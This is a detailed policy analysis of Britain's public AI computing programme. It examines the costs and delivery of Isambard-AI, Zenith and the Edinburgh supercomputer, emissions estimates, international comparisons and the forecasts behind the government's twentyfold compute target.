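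Expertise is harder to rent than computing power. The Bristol team could build Isambard-AI quickly because it was already installing a smaller machine, Isambard 3, in the same car park. The team assembled a first phase of 168 chips in two weeks, starting with an empty concrete pad. Those engineers now know how to run a large AI system, which helps the government judge what suppliers tell it. DSIT worries that the global cloud companies charge higher margins and bring in much of their equipment and talent from abroad. But one or two large machines would probably be enough to keep a skilled team, and Britain doesn't need a twentyfold expansion for that purpose.

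The government has in practice decided to both rent and own computing power. At October's neocloud price, the full £250 million set aside for cloud capacity would buy about 119 million H100-hours, as much as Isambard-AI could supply by running nonstop for two and a half years. Renting makes most sense for sudden peaks in demand and for testing new kinds of chip, while an owned machine is cheapest when it has steady work.

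### Pooling in America

The United States has tried a different way to spend less, by pooling existing capacity. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 non-government partners. The agencies offer time on supercomputers they own, and the companies contribute cloud credits, access to models and technical help. Researchers apply through a single programme, which matches them with one of these resources. By 2025 the pilot had supported several hundred projects, and the foundation was inviting bids to set up a permanent operations centre.

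Pooling is cheap for the government and quick to start, but the gifts are small. Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits at the launch. IntuitionLabs prices an H100-hour on Microsoft's cloud at $6.98, so the credits would buy about 2.9 million hours, or 6 per cent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. A federal task force had estimated in 2023 that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, far more than companies were likely to give away.

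Britain would also find the model hard to copy, because it has few other large public AI machines to pool. Donated credits make researchers depend on the donor companies, as they do in AISI's Alignment Project.

### What British users get from EuroHPC

European countries share the cost of new supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which combines money from the European Union and member countries to buy machines that a single country might not buy alone. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. EuroHPC has also organised AI Factories around such machines. These centres give companies and scientists computing time, training and technical support, and EuroHPC had chosen 19 of them by October 2025.

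Britain joined EuroHPC in 2024 through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It has an AI Factory "antenna", a smaller centre that connects users in one country to a factory in another, but doesn't host a factory itself. Under the terms in the UK government's *Apply to become an AI Factory Antenna* (2025), each country could propose only one antenna. EuroHPC would provide up to €5 million over three years if others matched it. The British government would contribute up to £2.5 million, about what Isambard-AI costs for 15 days.

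EPCC in Edinburgh runs the British antenna. According to EPCC's *Pilot-UK AI Factory Antenna*, the antenna offers training, consultancy and access to computing to start-ups, larger industrial companies and public bodies, especially in manufacturing, engineering and health. Its users can work remotely on the linked factory's supercomputer, and the antenna may also buy a small amount of hardware for fine-tuning and testing.

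An antenna does not give Britain its own machine or a vote on how a foreign host uses its share. A country that helps to pay for a EuroHPC supercomputer keeps part of the machine's time for national use, while an antenna has to agree terms with its factory. In its call for applicants, the government promised access but no particular number of GPU-hours. The antenna is not mainly for university researchers, although European machines have served them well, as the German one did for the chemistry team from Imperial College and DeepMind.

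Sharing works best when members need their largest runs at different times, because each can then use a bigger machine than it has paid for, but it works badly in a general shortage, when every government wants its own researchers served first. For £2.5 million the antenna looks like good value as a supplement, but it would be risky as a replacement unless Britain paid for a guaranteed share. That would in effect mean buying a supercomputer, though at a lower price per chip if the larger machine brought savings.

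### Energy and emissions

A rented or shared chip uses about as much electricity as an owned one, so renting or sharing changes where emissions happen but does not necessarily reduce them. Until 2026 the government maintained that emissions from AI computing would be tiny. DSIT's evidence annex of July 2025 estimated that all AI compute in Britain would emit between 25,000 and 142,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, less than 0.05 per cent of the national total.

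The climate journalist Josh Gabbatiss found that the official high estimate of 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 a year could not be right. It was based on 11.2 gigawatts of AI data centres, which would use about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at 90 per cent of capacity. That implies emissions of 1.6 grams per kilowatt-hour. At the government's 2030 target of 50 grams, the same data centres would emit about 4.4 million tonnes a year, 31 times the official figure. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, calculated that they would emit more than 30 million tonnes if they relied heavily on gas, roughly as much as Denmark.

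DSIT deleted its assessment after Gabbatiss asked about it, and published a new one in April 2026. It now expects 34 to 123 million tonnes over the ten years from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of the country's projected emissions. The old figures covered a single year, so dividing the new ones by ten allows a rough comparison. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) put the increase at around a hundredfold. The official correction, DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), attributes the change to "new analysis" and doesn't identify a mistake.

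The new range is wide because it combines uncertainty about demand with uncertainty about the electricity grid. The low figure is based on the smallest growth in compute and a grid that roughly meets the government's clean-power target. The high figure is based on the largest growth and the UK missing its goal of net zero emissions by 2050. Neither figure includes emissions from mining minerals for the hardware or disposing of it.

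Besides emitting carbon, data centres use large amounts of electricity, land and skilled labour. The energy regulator, Ofgem, counts 71 planned data centres with firm financial backing, which would need about 20 gigawatts, compared with average British electricity demand of around 37 gigawatts in 2025. CETEx's *UK Data Centres* (2026) warns that data centres are lengthening the queue for grid connections and competing for the electricians and engineers who build wind and solar farms. In its high-demand scenario, powering data centres entirely from renewables could take up to 610,000 hectares, two and a half times the area of Luxembourg. The industry replies that data centres sign long contracts with wind and solar farms and so help to pay for new ones. But unless those farms and the power lines are built in time, gas-fired power stations will meet much of the extra demand.

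These are serious objections to the government's plans for private data centres, but public research machines are a very small part of the problem. Isambard-AI would use about 44 gigawatt-hours a year at its full five megawatts. On a grid that met the target of 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would emit about 2,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Even if gas supplied all its power, it would emit about 17,500 tonnes, half of one per cent of the annual average in DSIT's lowest scenario. The expansion would matter more, because DSIT equates the extra 420 exaFLOPS with up to 0.2 gigawatts, which would emit about 88,000 tonnes a year on a grid that met the target. Renting the same capacity in Norway, where hydroelectric dams supply most of the power, would avoid much of that for research whose data can leave the country.

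## How far behind Britain is, and by which measure

The case for a twentyfold expansion depends partly on the claim that Britain is falling behind. In its evidence annex, DSIT warned that the country risked lagging as others bought more compute. For France it cited €109 billion, most of which private investors had pledged for commercial data centres. For India it cited $1.3 billion of government money, about as much as Britain's Compute Roadmap pledged for expanding the AIRR. The French total should be compared with private investment in British data centres rather than with public spending on the AIRR, which looks tiny beside it.

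People who say Britain is behind may mean that its supercomputers have slipped in the world rankings, that other governments own bigger machines, that the whole country has too few AI chips, or that supply won't keep up with forecast demand. The gap is much larger by some of these measures than by others, and a policy that closes one gap may not affect another.

### Places on the TOP500 list

Isambard-AI entered the TOP500 ranking in 11th place in June 2025 and stayed there that November. By June 2026 it was 15th, and Dawn had fallen from 92nd to 117th, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. Both fell because faster machines had opened elsewhere. Those machines also pushed Finland's LUMI and Italy's Leonardo, both faster than Isambard-AI, down to 11th and 12th, as IT-Online reported. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives the minimum score for the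 top 100 as 21.85 petaFLOPS, above Dawn's 19.46.

Any supercomputer falls in the rankings unless its owner upgrades it, and four places in a year is not a dramatic drop. But this drop came when the rankings were changing little. TOP500 counted only 27 new systems on its November 2026 list, the fewest ever, and the top ten hadn't changed since June.

TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* quotes the government's claim that Isambard-AI put Britain "back into the global top 10 for public supercomputing". The claim depends on the word "public", because ten machines were faster and two of them belonged to companies, Microsoft and the Italian oil company Eni.

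Britain also gained a place on the TOP500 list in June 2026, when Sunrise, a new machine at Culham in Oxfordshire, ranked 67th. Sunrise has the same AMD chips and the same score, 34.77 petaFLOPS, as the Dell machine that TOP500 listed at Cambridge. They may be two identical machines, or TOP500 may have listed one machine at two sites, in which case the score may not belong to Zenith.

The Top500 list is a poor guide to AI capacity because most of the largest AI clusters are missing from it. Entry is voluntary, and owners have to run the long 64-bit test across the whole machine and submit the result. A national laboratory gains prestige from this, but a company that trains models or rents out chips loses working time, shows competitors how much hardware it has, and gets a score for a kind of arithmetic its customers rarely use. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer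 Rankings This Time Around* noted that some owners run the test while checking a new machine but don't submit the score. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* pointed out that the June 2025 list lacked the machines used by the AI companies xAI and OpenAI.

Much of China's capacity is missing from the list too. According to Mete Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), China had submitted no new supercomputer since 2016. Then in June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the list in first place, with 2,198 petaFLOPS.

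The ranking leaves out a lot of computing power, as a rough calculation shows. Isambard-AI's score works out at about 40 teraFLOPS per chip. If the 220,000 NVIDIA chips that Anthropic gained through a single agreement did equally well, they would score about 8,700 petaFLOPS, which is four times as much as LineShine and more than any system on the list.

### Public machines in other countries

The AIRR is easier to judge against machines that other governments provide for research, and the figures are better because governments usually publish them. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* treats GPU counts for national supercomputers as exact and most counts for companies as estimates or announcements.

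Switzerland has an eighth of Britain's population, but its Alps supercomputer, which uses the same superchips as Isambard-AI, scores about 435 petaFLOPS, twice Isambard-AI's score. Germany's JUPITER is larger still, though other EuroHPC members share it. Tom's Hardware gave scores of 1,353 petaFLOPS for Frontier and 1,012 for Aurora, both owned by the US government. Together they have eleven times Isambard-AI's speed, while the US has five times Britain's population.

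These comparisons are a little unfair to Britain, because it built Isambard-AI for AI research, while scientists use most of the other machines heavily for simulation. El Capitan in California, which was the world's fastest until LineShine appeared, exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Britain is still well behind Switzerland and the United States in public capacity per person, but it has the 15th-fastest machine on the list, which puts it ahead of most countries.

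Britain's position in 2030 depends on what others build. The European Commission is upgrading EuroHPC's supercomputers into AI Factories by adding up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?*, and wants "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. If both the British and European plans succeed, Britain's entire public programme will reach about 106,000 H100-equivalents, the size of one small gigafactory. But the gigafactories are still a proposal, they would rely partly on private money, and companies would use much of their capacity.

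### All the AI chips in the country

Companies own most AI chips, so a country's total depends mainly on private investment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and all other countries.

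DSIT's annex puts Britain's AI data centre capacity at 0.5 gigawatts in 2025. DSIT's rule of thumb is that a gigawatt runs about a million high-end GPUs, so Britain would have up to 500,000. Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Britain's share would then be roughly 3 per cent at most, and probably less, since some of its chips must be weaker than an H100.

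Britain also produces about 3 per cent of the world's economic output, so on this estimate it has roughly as many AI chips as the size of its economy would suggest, or somewhat fewer. The United States is the exception, with about a quarter of world output and nearly three-quarters of the chips. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) also puts Britain's share of the world's computing power at about 3 per cent, and advises against racing to train frontier models.

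AI compute can be counted by where the chips are or by who owns them. A Microsoft data centre in London adds to Britain's total by the first measure and to America's by the second. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Several published comparisons make the gap look much bigger or smaller than this. The online map *UK public-sector AI compute* includes a chart comparing 4.1 million H100-equivalents in American data centres, most of them private, with Britain's public machines, which gives the United States about 750 times as much computing power. The map's notes warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, but readers who look only at the bars will miss the warning. Counting all the chips in both countries gives a ratio of about 25, or more if Britain has fewer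 than 500,000 chips.

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents and Britain 120,000. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026, about half the ranking's American figure, so the ranking must include machines that nobody had built yet. It also puts China below India and France, which had announced huge projects.

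Britain compares best when measured by its number of data centres. *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026) ranks it second in the world, but DSIT counted around 330 data centres, and *The UK's data centre boom* (Hahn, 2025) counted 266 for 2024. Any such count would also give a small server hall in Slough the same weight as a campus with 100,000 GPUs.

Britain's share of world data centre capacity will probably shrink even as its own capacity grows. DSIT expects the share to fall from 3 per cent in 2024 to 1.5 per cent in 2030, while British capacity rises from 1.8 to 3.3 gigawatts. For both forecasts to be right, world capacity would have to rise from 60 to 220 gigawatts.

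### The 5-gigawatt shortfall

DSIT's headline figure is a "compute gap" of up to 5 gigawatts by 2030. It comes from McKinsey, which forecast British supply and demand separately and subtracted one from the other.

To estimate supply, McKinsey counted data centres that companies were already expanding or had announced. It estimated unannounced ones from Britain's likely share of spending by the five largest cloud companies. It also allowed for slow grid connections and projects that never get built.

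Demand was harder to forecast. For businesses, McKinsey estimated how much each industry could gain from generative AI, how fast firms would adopt it and how much computing each use would need. It converted the resulting spending to gigawatts using an average operating cost per watt. For consumers, it forecast how often a person with internet access would use a chatbot each day and multiplied by the computing needed for each exchange. It then added training, based on the known costs of companies such as OpenAI, and ordinary computing such as websites and databases. It left out any large growth in frontier model training in Britain.

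The result was three forecasts of demand in 2030, of 5.1, 6.3 and 8.5 gigawatts. The annex also has two quite different figures for supply in that year. The text says 3.3 gigawatts, but a chart of the medium scenario shows 5.3. The size of the gap depends as much on this choice as on demand:

| Demand in 2030 | Shortfall if supply is 3.3 GW | Shortfall if supply is 5.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 5.1 GW | 1.8 GW | None |
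| Medium, 6.3 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
| High, 8.5 GW | 5.2 GW | 3.2 GW |

The 5-gigawatt figure combines the highest demand with the lower supply. McKinsey itself expected 3 gigawatts, a figure DSIT gives only in the methods description at the back. The annex calls the 3.3 gigawatts "base-supply", but it fits the pessimistic scenario best. Growth at a steady rate from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to that scenario's 5.4 in 2035 would reach 3.3 in 2030. In the medium scenario, which assumes that the government fixes the delays in connecting data centres to the grid, the expected gap is only 1 gigawatt.

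Events since have been closer to the pessimistic scenario. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, uses Ofgem's figures to show that about 73 gigawatts of data centres are waiting for a grid connection and only about 2 gigawatts have one. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that the largest planned AI site may not get enough power this decade. Spending on digital infrastructure also fell by 4 per cent in 2025, to £11.2 billion, according to official statistics cited by Stan (2026) in *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site*.

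But low supply does not prove a shortage. In *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, Alexander (2026) mapped the industry and found that much of its present capacity is unused. Some of that capacity may be reserved by customers or unsuitable for AI chips. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country is already running out.

"Gap" is also a misleading word for what McKinsey calculated, because much AI work can run abroad. If a British insurer sends its requests to a data centre in Ireland, the work gets done and Britain imports a service. DSIT accepts that existing data centres meet the demand that has to stay in the country. The published method also doesn't lower demand when British capacity becomes expensive. A better measure would count only the work that must stay in Britain for reasons of speed, law or security, but DSIT hasn't published a gap on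 that basis.

The AIRR would do little to close a gap of this size. The public-sector demand behind the twentyfold target is 0.2 gigawatts, which is 4 per cent of the 5-gigawatt shortfall, or 7 per cent of the 3-gigawatt one.

The target may also contain a mistake. DSIT equates 0.2 gigawatts with 420 exaFLOPS, or about 2,100 exaFLOPS per gigawatt, while Isambard-AI gets 21.6 AI exaFLOPS from five megawatts, or about 4,300 per gigawatt. McKinsey may have assumed much less efficient machines than Isambard-AI. Or it may have left out the doubling for sparsity that the government includes in AI exaFLOPS, since a million H100s drawing one gigawatt have a dense 8-bit peak of 1,979 exaFLOPS, close to DSIT's figure. If the doubling was left out, the forecast demand would be about 840 AI exaFLOPS, and the target would cover only half of it.

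### Technopolis and the four million H100s

A newer forecast is far higher. In November 2026 BIST published a study by the consultancy Technopolis. Salmon reports that the study put British demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031.

The current figure is equivalent to between 3.8 and 4.6 million H100s running day and night, or about a fifth of all the AI compute in the world. By Epoch's percentages, all countries outside the United States and China combined have only about 3.6 million. British users rely on American data centres, so their demand could exceed the number of chips in Britain, but hardly by this much. At a kilowatt each, the chips would need around 4 gigawatts, more than twice what all of Britain's data centres use for all computing.

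The study's figures also seem to contradict each other. Technopolis estimated that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of demand. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion GPU-hours is about 5 billion. Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million a year, about a hundredth of that, and no other British public machine could supply more than a small fraction of the rest.

One possible explanation is that the 15 per cent describes survey respondents rather than the national total. Another is that the total isn't in H100-hours. ARCHER2 could supply 6.6 billion CPU core-hours a year, so adding core-hours to GPU-hours without converting them would produce a total in the tens of billions from a few large machines. Both explanations are guesses. If the 15 per cent is right and Isambard-AI supplies nearly all of it, total demand would be around 320 million GPU-hours, or about 36,000 H100s running constantly.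 Until BIST or Technopolis explains the larger figure, nobody should use it to decide how many chips to buy.

The survey behind the study would have been a weak basis for a national total anyway. Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI* asked organisations about their current and expected computing use. techUK's *Call for input* invited one response from each organisation or research group, so a bank and a team of four doctoral students could each send one form. According to Salmon, Technopolis acknowledged that how it invited people probably attracted too many users of national machines.

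The forecast's growth rate is more believable than its starting point. Use would rise from 33 or 40 billion hours to 1.1 trillion in five years, roughly doubling every year, which is slower than the recent growth of AI compute worldwide. But the 2031 total has the same problem as the current one, since it would occupy about 126 million H100s, six times as many as the world had in May 2026.

A more practical measure is whether the public machines can meet their users' demand. Salmon reports that the first official evaluation of the AIRR, by the consultancy London Economics, found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but that demand was beginning to approach the limit as more ways to get access opened. This suggests that Britain needs more public capacity than it has, but does not show that it needs twenty times as much.

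### What twentyfold growth does to Britain's share

A twentyfold increase in five years sounds like catching up. It means multiplying capacity by the fifth root of 20 each year:

20^(1/5) ≈ 1.82

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so world capacity may be growing faster than the British target. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at about the same rate, because most of the chips in use are recent. The table assumes that world capacity grows 2.5 times a year and that Britain meets its target at an even pace, although Britain's capacity will actually jump whenever a new machine opens.

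| Year | British public capacity (2025 = 1) | World capacity (2025 = 1) | British public share (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2026 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 73 |
| 2027 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 53 |
| 2028 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 39 |
| 2029 | 11.0 | 39.1 | 28 |
| 2030 | 20.0 | 97.7 | 20 |

If Britain met its 2030 target, it would have twenty times as much public compute but only a fifth of its former share of the world total. Isambard-AI and Dawn together equal about 5,600 H100s, or 1/3,100 of the world total at the end of 2025. That share would fall to 1/15,700 by 2030. To keep its share, Britain would need about 2,150 AI exaFLOPS, five times the target.

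The world may not keep up this pace. Growth in new capacity was around sixfold in 2023, then slowed to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI notes that annual spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion, so a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. If world capacity only doubled each year, it would be 32 times as large by 2030, and Britain's share would fall by a little over a third. Britain would keep its share if world growth slowed to 1.8 times a year. But Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in total capacity at 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, Britain's share would fall to a twentieth of its starting level.

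### Which gap matters to whom

Most scientists can tolerate a fall in Britain's share of world compute, because a project that fits on Isambard-AI today will still fit however many chips Meta buys. They have more reason to compare Britain's public machines with those in Germany and Switzerland, where their competitors work and where they might move. They also need to know how many good projects are waiting for computing time, which neither the TOP500 nor a forecast in gigawatts measures.

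AI safety researchers have more reason to worry about growth rates, because the models they study grow with the industry's computing power. If the largest training runs grow as fast as world compute, a public programme that grows 1.8-fold a year will be able to reproduce a shrinking fraction of each. But safety researchers can examine open-weight models without training them, so Britain's total matters less to them than how large a model one public machine can handle and how much of that machine they can use at once.

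The important measures for national control and growth are Britain's total capacity, who owns it, and how much work has to stay in the country. The 5-gigawatt gap is relevant here, though it is a worst case and includes work that could go abroad. Even a fully delivered AIRR would hardly reduce it. Ministers who want to close the gap should spend more of their effort on grid connections, and those who fear another American shutdown should ask how much of the new capacity American companies will own.

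Critics of the spending can accept nearly all of these figures and still deny that they matter. Britain makes few of its own aircraft and smartphones, and buys them from abroad without much trouble. On this view, having too little compute in Britain does harm only if users can't rent what they need elsewhere at a reasonable price, as happened in the shortage of spring 2026.

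## Whether governments deliver the capacity they promise

Britain's share of the world's computing power in 2030 depends first on whether the twentyfold expansion happens. Since 2023 the government has finished one large AI supercomputer, most of a year late, and cancelled another, which it later revived. Most of the capacity it has promised for 2030 does not yet have a site.

### How Bristol built a machine in two years

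At the start of July 2023, officials asked Britain's supercomputer operators whether any of them could house and run a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol could, partly through luck. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, its first two Isambard machines had been housed at the Met Office in Exeter, but the third could not go there, so the team had already found a car park with five megawatts of power and was buying a modular data centre to put on it.

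A modular data centre arrives on lorries in factory-made sections, with power and cooling equipment included. It needs a concrete base and connections to electricity and the network, but no conventional building. The car park was on a science park, where planning applications took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the centre of Bristol.

DSIT first called the university about the project on 18 August 2023, and by mid-October the university had awarded the contract to HPE. Work on the concrete base began in late November. The sections arrived on 11 March 2024, and the installers put them together in 24 hours. The first 168 chips were running factory tests on 26 March, five days before the grant's deadline for this phase.

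The other 5,280 chips took much longer. The grant terms published by the University of Bristol set a date of 30 September 2024 for the full machine, with a warning that factors outside the university's control might delay it. The main system needed its own data centre next to the first, and groundwork began only after the first phase was in place, about six months before the deadline, so the timetable was probably never realistic. On 30 June 2025 a government notice, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), still described the machine as "soon" to be fully operational. Olson dates its official start to July 2025, and users had the full system from August.

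Isambard-AI was about ten months late, and the project took 23 months from the first call instead of the planned 13. At full output, the machine can provide nearly 40 million GPU-hours in ten months. The delay also used up part of the hardware's useful life, since the H100 had been on sale for almost three years when the machine opened.

Even so, 23 months is fast for a public project of this size. Salmon reports that the first official evaluation called the set-up "remarkable" for its speed, compared with the several years government infrastructure usually takes.

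### The Edinburgh machine

In October 2023, a month after the Bristol award, the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of Britain's first exascale supercomputer. An exascale machine can do a billion billion 64-bit calculations a second, between four and five times Isambard-AI's measured speed. The Edinburgh machine was intended mainly for scientific simulation.

In November the chancellor promised a further £500 million for AI computing over two financial years, to expand the AIRR beyond Bristol and Cambridge. UKRI's *Host sites for the next wave of UK government AI infrastructure* invited organisations to bid for the money by 13 February 2024. Each system had to have at least 2,000 GPUs or the equivalent and be operating by March 2026. The £500 million would have paid for about 9,000 superchips, or 36 AI exaFLOPS, at Isambard-AI's cost per superchip, including five years of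 running costs.

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and shelved both projects in August, cancelling £800 million for Edinburgh and the £500 million for the AIRR. Ministers said the Conservatives had announced the money without allocating it. The Conservatives denied that the projects were unfunded and blamed Labour for cutting them. According to Salmon, the argument over the Edinburgh money was long.

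Each side had a point. The chancellor's Autumn Statement included the £500 million, and UKRI ran a competition based on that announcement. But the Treasury had set departments' budgets only up to March 2025, and much of the spending on both projects would have come after that. UKRI's call for bids described the money only as "potentially available".

A government can commit money beyond the end of a budget period if it signs an agreement to do so. Bristol's grant runs to December 2029, long after the budget period ended in March 2025, and it survived the change of government. It rested on an agreement that UKRI and the government body sponsoring the project had made in October 2023. The Conservatives left office before signing an agreement for Edinburgh.

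Labour restored the Edinburgh project in its Spending Review of June 2025, with a budget of up to £750 million. The UK Government's Compute Roadmap, published a month later, replaced the exascale target with a capacity that would put the machine among "the top 5 supercomputers of today". The fifth-fastest supercomputer at the time scored 561 petaFLOPS, so a little over half an exaFLOPS would be enough. The government planned to open the machine in 2027.

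EPCC, which will run the machine, now expects it to enter service in the first quarter of 2028. Procurement began at the end of July 2026, 13 months after the government restored the funding, and EPCC expects a supplier to be chosen in early 2027.

The site has had a new computer room and a large power supply since December 2020, so a lack of space or electricity doesn't explain the wait. Builders are now extending the room's power capacity from 6 megawatts to 30, of which the supercomputer can use 24. EPCC says the work is on schedule.

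Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, wrote that it was "disappointing that the UK has not moved more quickly", though he saw one benefit in the delay, because scientists had used the time to adapt many common programs to run on GPUs. He called it inexplicable that UKRI had decided to close ARCHER2 more than a year before its replacement arrives.

Counting the AIRR money, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of projects in 2024 and a year later pledged up to £2 billion for public computing. Researchers will get better chips for the money than they would have got in 2025, but at least two years later. If the original AIRR expansion had gone ahead on time and at Bristol's prices, the programme would have had almost 60 AI exaFLOPS by spring 2026, instead of about 22.

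### The 420-exaFLOPS target

The Edinburgh machine will run some AI work, but the government funds it separately from the AIRR, so it doesn't count towards the twentyfold target. That target is to raise the AIRR from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030, or about 106,000 H100-equivalents by the same peak measure. The government has pledged over £1 billion for this and expects annual investment to rise gradually, passing £300 million in 2029.

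The £1 billion budget looks small for another 400 AI exaFLOPS. Isambard-AI's 21.6 AI exaFLOPS cost £225 million to build, or £10.4 million each. At that price, another 400 would cost more than £4 billion. To stay within budget, the government would have to pay about £2.5 million each, a quarter of what it paid for Isambard-AI.

Newer chips do far more calculations for the money, so the government has good reason to buy most of its computing power late in the decade. But waiting leaves researchers with little extra capacity in the meantime, and unspent money is easy to cancel, as the events of 2024 showed.

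The Roadmap explains an exaFLOP only as a quintillion calculations per second, without specifying the precision of the numbers involved. The figure of 21 exaFLOPs for 2025 uses 8-bit arithmetic. Many newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, usually at least twice as fast, so officials could get much closer to 420 on paper by counting 4-bit calculations instead.

### Zenith

Zenith is the only new supercomputer to have joined the AIRR since the government set the target. In January 2026, ministers promised to increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by that spring (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The first users arrived in August, only a few months late. The hardware was probably ready earlier, because a Cambridge machine that is almost certainly Zenith had completed the TOP500 test by June. The University of Cambridge's official launch notice,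 *Zenith*, describes 18 months of intense work by the university's computing team.

The Cambridge machine's capacity has to be worked out from other figures. The number of processor cores that TOP500 lists for it matches 72 servers with eight AMD chips each, or 576 chips in total. AMD advertises about 10 petaFLOPS per chip for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, so the machine would supply about 5.8 AI exaFLOPS, close to six times Dawn's 1. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* gives a figure of 6.76 AI exaFLOPS for Sunrise, the machine at Culham that uses the same chips. The energy department funds Sunrise for fusion research, so it presumably doesn't count towards the AIRR's target.

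Zenith may not count in full either, because the AIRR shares it with the National Compute Resource. If the AIRR's share of the machine matches DSIT's share of the cost (£16 million of £36 million), the AIRR gets about 2.6 AI exaFLOPS.

### Cloud capacity

The official page *AI Research Resource* (2025) added a call for cloud users in July 2026, but the government has not said how much capacity it is renting with its cloud budget of up to £250 million.

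Rented hours are also hard to compare with a target in exaFLOPS. At October's neocloud price, the full budget would buy 119 million H100-hours. Spread over four years, that is equivalent to 3,400 chips running constantly, or 13 AI exaFLOPS. If the government saved all the money for 2030, it could rent 13,600 chips for that year and count 54 AI exaFLOPS toward the target, but it would have no money left for 2031.

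### The mixed-chip supercomputer

Most of the target therefore depends on one project, the £750 million mixed-chip (officially "heterogeneous") supercomputer that the prime minister announced in June 2026. It will combine ordinary AI chips from an established manufacturer with newer designs made for inference, and possibly a quantum computer later. Specialised chips account for £400 million of the budget, including the £150 million advance promise. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to possible hosts, the other £350 million must cover the established hardware, the data centre and its infrastructure.

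The first phase should open in early 2028 and use up to 10 megawatts. The second should follow in the financial year 2029/30 and bring the total to between 20 and 30 megawatts. DSIT has not published a figure in exaFLOPS for either phase.

| Part of the AIRR | Cost of building or renting | AI exaFLOPS | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225m | 21.6 | Open since summer 2025 |
| Zenith | £36m | About 5.8 (estimate) | Open since August 2026 |
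| Cloud capacity | Up to £250m | 13 to 54 (estimate) | First call in July 2026 |
| Mixed-chip machine | £750m | Not published | Early 2028 and 2029/30 |
| Target for the whole programme | Over £1bn of new money | 420 | 2030 |

Isambard-AI and Zenith together supply about 27 AI exaFLOPS, between 6 and 7 per cent of the target. Adding the cloud estimate brings the total to between 41 and 81. The mixed-chip machine would therefore have to supply roughly 340 to 380 to meet the target, unless the government funds another machine.

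On DSIT's own assumptions about progress in chips, this is just about possible. With a budget of £750 million, the machine would have to cost between £2 million and £2.2 million per AI exaFLOPS. Zenith, an expansion of an existing facility, cost about £6.2 million per AI exaFLOPS. If chip performance doubled every 2.2 years and prices per chip stayed the same, that cost would fall to about £2.1 million by the end of 2029. At DSIT's slower rate of 31 per cent a year, it would fall only to £2.4 million, and the whole budget would buy about 310 AI exaFLOPS.

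Both calculations are generous. They assume that the government buys everything at the end of 2029 and spends the whole £750 million on equipment as cheap as Zenith's, but it has to buy the first phase well before 2028 and also pay for a data centre. Even if the machine used the full 30 megawatts, it would have to deliver 2.6 to 2.9 times as much computing per megawatt as Isambard-AI. The new inference chips might achieve that, but nobody has sold them commercially yet. They may also be of little use for training models, although they would count equally towards the target.

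Isambard-AI might close before it can count towards the AIRR's target of 420 AI exaFLOPS. The grant terms expected its five years of operation to end in December 2029, but with a start in the summer of 2025 they would end in the summer of 2030. Without an extension or a replacement, the AIRR could lose 21.6 AI exaFLOPS in the same year that it is supposed to meet the target.

### The search for a site

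DSIT asked possible hosts to respond to a request for information by 10 August 2026. The request did not commit the government to anything. DSIT may next draw up a shortlist and hold a selection process, and the secretary of state would make the final decision. By early December the government had not announced a host.

The lead organisation must be eligible for UKRI funding and have experience of running large national computing services, which rules out most organisations. This is narrower than the Roadmap, in which the government hoped that private companies would help to design, build and perhaps operate new AIRR machines. Companies can still join a partnership, but a research organisation has to lead it.

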